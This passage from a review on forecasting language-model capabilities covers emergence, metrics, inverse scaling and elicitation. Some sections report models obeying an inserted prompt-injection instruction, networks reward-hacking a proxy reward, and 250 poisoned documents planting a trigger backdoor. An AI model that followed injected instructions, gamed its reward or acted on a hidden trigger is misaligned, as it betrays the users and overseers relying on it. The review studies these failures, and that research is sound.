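There is also the practical objection, made by Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, that the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A computer program with one wrong token in ten usually doesn't run, so the nine correct tokens are of little use. For someone worried about what a model's users can do with it, the rise from 11% to 60% is real, even if the per-token improvement behind it was gradual. The metric argument still offers a possible early warning, because partial credit can show progress before the strict score does.

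### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

The early warning works only if the smoother measure rises first. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked this by training more than 30 models on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Size had become a poor guide to performance by then, since Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered data.

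Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and the school mathematics set GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam sets with smoother measures. The probability that the model gave to the right answer stayed flat and turned upwards at the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it got no better than 0.75 before the turning point. A model that knows nothing can get 0.75 on a four-option question by giving each option 25%:

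(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

A model's Brier score can therefore improve because the model spreads probability more evenly across the options, even though it still can't identify the correct answers. This may explain some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo obtained with the Brier score, although the two groups used different models and tests. Snell and colleagues also found that the jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained when they used a probability-based measure.

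Developers can sometimes predict when a model will cross a loss threshold. Under the invented scaling law from earlier, with an irreducible loss of 1.50, a small model with a loss of 2.50 would need about 11 times more compute to reach 2.2, and a developer can forecast that quite accurately. But Du and colleagues knew the threshold was 2.2 only because some of their models had crossed it. They also warn that loss values from different training texts aren't comparable, so the 2.2 threshold doesn't transfer to models trained on other text.

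It's also unclear which ability appears at the threshold. To do well on MMLU, a model needs both subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the required multiple-choice format. Earlier studies suggest that the format causes much of the jump in scores. If so, a small model that scores at chance might have more knowledge than its score suggests, and the jump would be real but would overstate the gain in knowledge.

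### Why multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests make forecasting harder for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains it by following a score through each step of its calculation. The tester usually starts with the probability that the model gives to each option out of everything it could have written, then divides each probability by their total so that they add up to 100%. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice, and the model gets a point if that option is correct.

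The first step depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, which tends to rise smoothly with scale. The second also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. In a made-up example, a small model gives 2% to the correct answer, 1% to one wrong answer and 0.5% to each of two others. The correct answer's share is 2/4, or 50%, and the model gets the point. A larger model gives 6% to the correct answer, 8% to a tempting wrong answer and 1% to each of the others. The correct answer's share falls to 6/16, or 37.5%, and the model loses the point, even though it gives the correct answer three times the probability the small model did.

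To find out how much this matters, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute within each family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the correct answer. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only 40% did. Marking the option with the largest share as right or wrong lowered the correlations further, and the other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

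Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't make performance predictable again, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. A smooth measure can therefore remove a jump and still be hard to extrapolate, which qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper, by the same first author, to use smooth measures for forecasting.

These correlations are for single questions, and an average over a whole benchmark is easier to predict, as it was in the back-tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that researchers might also find scaling laws for the wrong answers, and forecast right and wrong answers together.

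### Flat averages that hide movement

An overall score can also stay flat because two opposing trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the easiest questions, performance first improved with scale, then got worse, then improved steadily. On the hardest ones, it got worse before it improved. Among the smaller models, gains on easy questions offset losses on hard ones, so the overall score hardly changed. The overall score rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

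One hard question is about where heat doesn't flow from and to under the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse on this question than one that guesses.

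Wu and Lo used these trends to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, then averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the BIG-Bench arithmetic test and a set of questions in Persian, the forecasts followed the actual rise better than a standard S-shaped curve did.

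The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how well the models below the jump had answered them. Even if those models were only becoming more confident in random opinions as they grew, their results would seem to improve on the questions they happened to get right and worsen on the others. Wu and Lo also located the jump by eye and chose curve shapes to match patterns they had already seen. Still, their smoother measure is useful evidence in the metric dispute, because it removed the jump on the Persian questions but not on MMLU or arithmetic. The metric argument therefore seems right about some tests and wrong about others.

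### Chance differences between training runs

Almost all of these studies plot one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens after training the same model many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data.

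Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The results fell into two clusters, with some runs adding the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped suddenly.

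A single training run at each size can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. The average scores over many runs are 8%, 40% and 72%. But a developer who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing the score jump from zero to 80% and stay there, and the jump is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size. Another developer with the same data and methods could see the jump at a different size.

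Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. The smallest models never succeeded, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore overestimate the size the task requires if the runs near the minimum failed.

The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the largest loss on any single token. This is evidence against the idea that scoring rules alone make abilities seem to appear suddenly. It is also evidence against the original account of emergence, in which an ability becomes available at one particular scale.

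Training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. They reset the final attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0%, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a group scoring 25% or above. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or more.

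This shows that two clusters can occur in a real language model, but most of that model's parameters came from a single original training run. Whether frontier models vary as much from seed to seed is unknown, since their developers rarely train the same model twice.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

All of this evidence comes from test scores or losses. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that a sharp curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They prefer to ask whether a compact mechanism inside the model accounts for the ability, and whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. Researchers have applied this test to only a handful of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt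 changes in continuous measures taken inside small models, so a continuous measure doesn't guarantee a smooth result there either.

A developer can't wait for this research to mature, and would settle for knowing roughly when a score will leave the floor.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues developed a method for cases where every available model scores at chance. It relies on their finding that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. The method works as follows:

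1. Take checkpoints of a small model at different points in its pretraining, and record each one's pretraining loss. All of them score near chance when given only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the task several times, using random subsets of the training data that range from the full set down to a few hundred examples. Test every resulting model.
3. For each amount of data, describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards: score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs.
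4. Describe how the bend moves with the amount of fine-tuning data, D, using what Snell and colleagues call an emergence law: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. In practice they fit this formula and the one for the scores together.
5. Extend the emergence law down to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the pretraining loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

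As an invented example, suppose the bend comes at a loss of 2.75 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.52 with 1,000 and 2.29 with 100. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers the loss at the bend by 0.23, so with a five-example prompt the bend should come at about 1.99. If the best available model has a loss of 2.10, it can't yet show the ability with that prompt. Under the earlier invented scaling law, getting from 2.10 to 1.99 would take about four times as much compute.

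Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model OpenLLaMA, then compared the forecast with the point where the ability appeared in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss.

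To find out how far ahead the method could forecast, they removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit and repeated the forecast. By their standard, it succeeded at most 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. Three of the GSM8K checkpoints were technically already past the bend, although they scored under 3%.

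A tolerance of 0.1 in loss is wide. In the invented example, if the true bend were at 1.89 instead of 1.99, the ability would need about 18 times more compute instead of four. If it were at 2.09, the next, slightly larger model would have it. Snell and colleagues' errors were often much smaller than 0.1, but a forecast they count as a success could still be of little use for deciding when to test again.

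They also tried a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark, with Meta's LLaMA 2. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because no LLaMA 2 that large exists.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It might speed up a change that more pretraining would also have produced, or bring out something the model had already learned. They expect the method to be less reliable for models with a different architecture or training method, and for tasks that combine many skills. Many dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, involve tasks of that kind.

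### What a tester can conclude from a score at chance

Suppose a developer's model scores zero out of 100 on a test with ten-token answers, and the developer plans to train a successor with ten times more compute. On the original account of emergence, the zero gives no information about how the successor will score, so the developer has to test the successor itself. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss scored alike whatever their size, which suggests testing the successor during training. Its checkpoints would pass through the critical loss, below which the ability appears, before training ends.

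The metric argument implies that the developer should first check whether the model's true score is really zero. A model with a true score of 3% would still get zero out of 100 about one time in twenty. By the p¹⁰ formula, that model gets each token right about 70% of the time, and a successor that got 90% of tokens right would score about 35%. The developer should therefore add questions, give partial credit, and check whether partial scores have been rising across the smaller models. Flat partial scores would be only weak reassurance, because some abilities still jump when measured with smooth metrics.

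If the test is multiple-choice, the developer should also record the probability of every option along with the final choice, and analyze easy and hard questions separately. On questions with four options, a model can score 25% by guessing on everything, or by knowing some answers and picking tempting wrong answers on other questions. The second model may be much closer to a sudden improvement.

Zhao and colleagues' results mean that a score of zero may partly reflect bad luck. If 20% of training runs at that size would produce the ability, a single run will fail to produce it 80% of the time, and three runs will all fail about half the time. A developer could therefore retrain at the same size and get a model that passes the test.

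Fine-tuning gives the most direct information. If a few hundred examples raise the score well above chance, the model arguably already has the ability for safety purposes. Google's 2024 framework, for example, counts what foreseeable fine-tuning would add. If the score rises only with much more data, the developer can fit an emergence law. But a tenfold increase in compute is more than twice as far ahead as that method has successfully forecast, so the developer would have to repeat the process on checkpoints of the successor. If fine-tuning doesn't change the score, there is no bend to fit and the method gives no forecast.

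## Which test results get worse or reverse as models grow?

The forecasts described so far mostly assume that a larger model will do at least as well as a smaller one. On some tests the larger model does worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. A developer who uses a small model's results on such a test to predict a large model's will expect fewer failures than users encounter.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

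*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument that the task mattered, and plots of scores for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't use, to exclude tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because a task with wrong official answers would show inverse scaling too. On every winning task, these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

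The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 of them won third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. Since the entrants were looking for failures, the contest shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that starts like a famous one but ends differently. One prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow", but larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on text they memorised in training and less on the prompt's instructions.

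Another task, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. For example, a model has to pick which one a beagle is not, a dog or a pigeon. Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Above roughly 10²² FLOP of training compute, many model families fell below 50%.

As with the question about heat flow in the previous section, knowing the subject but overlooking the "not" lowers the score. A small formula, made up for this explanation, shows how the score can later recover. Suppose a model understands the format and knows that a beagle is a dog with probability k, and otherwise guesses. If it does know, it notices the "not" with probability t, and answers wrongly if it doesn't. Then:

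score = ½(1 − k) + k·t = ½ + k(t − ½)

A small model with k = 0 scores 50%, a medium one with k = 0.8 and t = 0.1 scores 18%, and a large one with k = 0.95 and t = 0.9 scores 88%. A developer who had tested only the small and medium models would expect the large one to do even worse. Extrapolating k and t separately would have been safer than extrapolating the score, because both rose with size.

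### Trends that turned around

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports how Google's PaLM models performed on the contest's eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved steadily on one, and kept getting worse on four.

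Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question without the "not", and that medium-sized models learn the distractor while larger ones learn to ignore it. They didn't test this explanation. They also warn that measuring the distractor alone, which would amount to measuring k separately, is imperfect because the two tasks may affect each other.

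The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On Memo Trap and NeQA, two of the six such tasks, the largest PaLM was less accurate than the smallest. GPT-4 got nearly perfect scores on a logic task that most large models had failed, but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

The prompt can also change the trend. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, none of the four remaining tasks got steadily worse with size. Forecasting inverse scaling therefore partly requires forecasting how people will use the model, and most users don't supply solved examples.

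Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. The task Prompt Injection asks a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. One sentence is an instruction to list the Seven Dwarves instead. The smallest models couldn't do the basic task. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, then got worse in every model family as models began to obey the inserted instruction. GPT-3 took about 300 times more compute than that, so a developer with only small models would have seen steady improvement.

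Two of the model series that did worst on this task at large scale had extra training to follow instructions or to please human raters. But the test measured loss, so part of the decline could come from the models growing more confident in wrong answers they would have given anyway.

### Forecasts that miss a sudden fall

The prize tasks were mostly short puzzles. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger reported inverse scaling on a more practical task, forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall. They tested 29 models on simulated and real series of this kind, including epidemics and house prices.

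Merrill and colleagues asked each model for five values, which it expected the outcome to stay below with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% probability. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and calculated how that ranking correlated with forecast quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

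| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics with a sudden fall | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a similar fall | +0.61 |
| Real measles outbreaks, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Real measles outbreaks, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The problem seems to come from accelerating growth followed by a fall. A sudden fall alone doesn't cause it, since more capable models did better on the linear series. More capable models detected the growth better and extended it further, which raised their 90% value but changed their 10% value much less. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, followed the trend anyway, and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

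The measles result is the most useful real-world result because it covers all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962. Merrill and colleagues chose their COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that the trend had broken, so those cases can't show how often the problem occurs. Even for measles, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.69 to −0.03, so the strength of the effect is quite uncertain.

Telling the models what they were forecasting sometimes helped. Adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease changed the 20-week measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 in the 23 models that answered enough of these questions. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked directly.

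### Why one threshold hid the problem

A yes-or-no forecasting question asks whether the outcome will pass one value, such as whether cases will exceed 100 a week. The usual score is again the Brier score, which for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

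CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome. The bracketed term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better for both measures.

Suppose two models forecast weekly cases in an epidemic, and the actual number turns out to be 50. Model A gives a 50% chance of 50 cases and a 50% chance of 400. Model B gives a 60% chance of 50 cases and a 40% chance of 2,000.

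On whether cases will exceed 100, A scores 0.5² = 0.25 and B scores 0.4² = 0.16, so B looks better. Under CRPS, A's penalty is 0.25 for every threshold between 50 and 400, which gives 87.5. B's penalty is 0.16 for every threshold between 50 and 2,000, which gives 312, more than three times as much. The yes-or-no score doesn't depend on how far above 100 B placed its 40% chance. A would have scored better on whether cases would exceed 1,000, because A gave that no chance and B gave it 40%.

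Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in questions about a strategy game. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.45. On matching questions about the actual value, the correlation was −0.42 at the furthest horizon. The more capable models did better again when their five-value forecasts were used to calculate a single-threshold Brier score, so the scoring rule reversed the trend, not the question format.

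The study is mostly about capability rather than size. Its only direct comparison of sizes used the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. On simulated epidemics that collapsed, both size and post-training increased the long-range error, and the two effects compounded. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of these series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This is good evidence that size contributes, but it covers only two sizes from one model family.

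Someone preparing a hospital for the worst season might still prefer the more capable models, because their higher 90% values tracked severe measles outbreaks better. These models did worse on average because most outbreaks were mild. To predict how a larger model would do at this job, a developer would need to extrapolate its errors at high values and long horizons, since its accuracy at one cutoff can keep improving while these errors grow.

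### Training against an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on a proxy reward, which only approximates what they want, the true reward. Early in training, raising the proxy reward usually raises the true reward too. With enough optimisation, the model may find outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small control networks, not language models, on nine flawed proxy rewards they had written. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In each simulation, the networks' parameter counts varied by a factor of at least 100. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks became more capable, and in four of these cases it dropped suddenly.

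In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. In a made-up example, if 20 highway cars and one merging car all travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the merging car stops and the others travel at 22, the average rises to 20.95, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

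At these sudden changes, the proxy reward rose quickly while the true reward fell. A developer who tracked only the proxy would have mistaken the failure for a breakthrough. Checking beforehand that the two rewards agree doesn't solve this, since they were positively correlated in most of the cases where the networks exploited the flaw. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each network with a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

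The traffic proxy was a fixed rule, but chatbot developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

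One way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows:

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among more answers increases d. The true reward is zero at d = 0, peaks at d = a/(2b), and then falls.

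Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1, so the peak is at d = 5. A tester who measures the reward at d = 3 gets 2.1. A straight line from the origin through that point predicts 5.6 at d = 8, but the true value is 1.6.

| d | Answers per prompt needed | True reward | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 | 3.5 |
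| 8 | About 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 | 5.6 |

The second column shows that best-of-n could never reach d = 8 in practice. The invented values only illustrate the shape of the curve. In the real experiments, the true reward began to fall within the range Gao and colleagues could test.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula predicted the true reward well at n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. This is one of the few advance predictions in this area, and it extrapolated to more optimisation on the same models.

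### Optimisation pressure is not model size

The d in the formula measures optimisation pressure, not model size, so a small model and a large one can both be at d = 3. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same, though two model sizes are too few to establish a rule.

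The size of the reward model had a clearer effect: as it grew, b fell smoothly, so the true reward could rise for longer. If b fell from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example, the peak would move from d = 5 to d = 10, and the true reward at d = 8 would be 4.8 instead of 1.6. A developer planning to train a larger chatbot would therefore have to forecast how far training will push the chatbot and how a and b depend on the reward model.

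This seems to conflict with the traffic result, where larger networks did more harm. The results may differ partly because Pan and colleagues compared networks after training, when larger ones had often reached higher proxy rewards, while Gao and colleagues compared language models at equal d. The rewards also had different kinds of flaw. Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the formula may fail for models that are.

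A safe limit on d found with one training method is also a poor guide to the limit for another. With reinforcement learning, the formula becomes R(d) = d(a − b·log d), and the same improvement takes far more KL divergence than with best-of-n.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the formulas to include the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the extended formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

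### Poisoned data: a number or a percentage?

Some safety results depend on which quantity a researcher holds constant as models grow. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants documents in the training data. The documents can create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

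Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On this assumption, an attack on a larger model requires more documents and is less practical, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

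The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Someone who had tested only the smallest model and extrapolated the percentage instead of the number of documents would have predicted that the largest needed about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number that worked.

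The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results cover simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. The largest model they tested is also much smaller than frontier models. The number of documents needed stayed constant over a 20-fold range of model sizes, and nobody knows whether it would over a several-hundred-fold range.

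### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. Consistent failure is more worrying if it means that the model is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between the two changes with model size and task difficulty. They used a standard division of error:

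error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The researchers usually ran at least 30 attempts at each question to measure it.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of these models, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The study also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend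 on the hardest questions was noisy.

Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model becomes less erratic in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.50, of which 0.30 is squared bias and 0.20 is variance, while a larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is squared bias and 0.15 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 40% to 75%, although variance has fallen. On the hardest MMLU questions, incoherence grew because variance fell more slowly with size than bias did. A developer who wants to know how the next model will fail should therefore extrapolate bias and variance separately, for tasks as long and as hard as those users will give it.

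If a model's failures come mostly from variance, testing it once per question can easily miss them, and a larger model may need more repeats. Averaging several answers reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, but this is often impossible once a model has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited, because nearly all their measurements come from tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe the training objective wasn't meaningfully wrong. They acknowledge that a wrong objective could create a bias that comes to dominate as models improve. The larger traffic networks that stopped the merging car consistently failed because of this kind of bias.

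## How does scale change what testers can draw out of a model?

The comparisons so far mostly varied the model, but a score also depends on elicitation. A prompt or a round of fine-tuning that does nothing for a small model can greatly help a large one. The elicitation gap in the first section's formula may therefore differ between the smaller model, G(s₁), and the larger one, G(s₂), even if testers work equally hard on both.

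### Techniques that help only large models

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually by showing it a few worked solutions. When Wei and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, actually harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. At 68 billion it helped. Other techniques began to help at very different sizes:

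| Technique | Model | Smallest size that benefited | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to write intermediate results when adding 8-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million parameters | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Instruction tuning | FLAN, a tuned LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into easier ones | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
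| Adding explanations to the solved examples in a prompt | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

A tester who tried chain-of-thought prompting on the smaller LaMDA models, saw no improvement, and used ordinary prompts from then on would have badly underestimated Google's later PaLM models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared published results and found that chain-of-thought prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than growing the model to 540 billion parameters did.

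A size cutoff found on one kind of test doesn't carry over to others. On questions about sports, chain-of-thought prompting helped even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM more than a roughly ninefold increase in size did.

The sizes in the table are also rough, because each family had only a few models. For instruction tuning, the step from 8 billion to 68 billion parameters was a 19-fold increase in training compute, and the benefit could have begun anywhere in between. The size needed also depends on the model's architecture. Wei and colleagues mention a later study that got instruction tuning to work on smaller models using Google's T5 architecture.

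Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason step by step, so testers rarely have to decide whether to ask for it. Testers still choose tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning data, often after trials on a cheaper model, and could make the same mistake with any of them.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

It is hard to say whether a calculator helps a model more than a better prompt does, because points on different tests aren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. Then:

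compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

A gain of 1 means the technique had no effect, and a gain of 5 means it improved performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would have.

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. The original model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the extra training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.1% of that. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, a gain equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. On question answering it beat a model that had taken 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a gain of more than 7 times. On translation it hardly improved, even with the translation system.

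Davidson and colleagues wrote "more than" because they had to work from published scores. Toolformer beat GPT-3, but nobody had trained a larger GPT-3 to find out how much compute it would need to match Toolformer. The estimate could also be too high, because the definition assumes that both models used their compute efficiently. GPT-3 trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the later Chinchilla rule calls for about 20. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the true gain may be below 20-fold.

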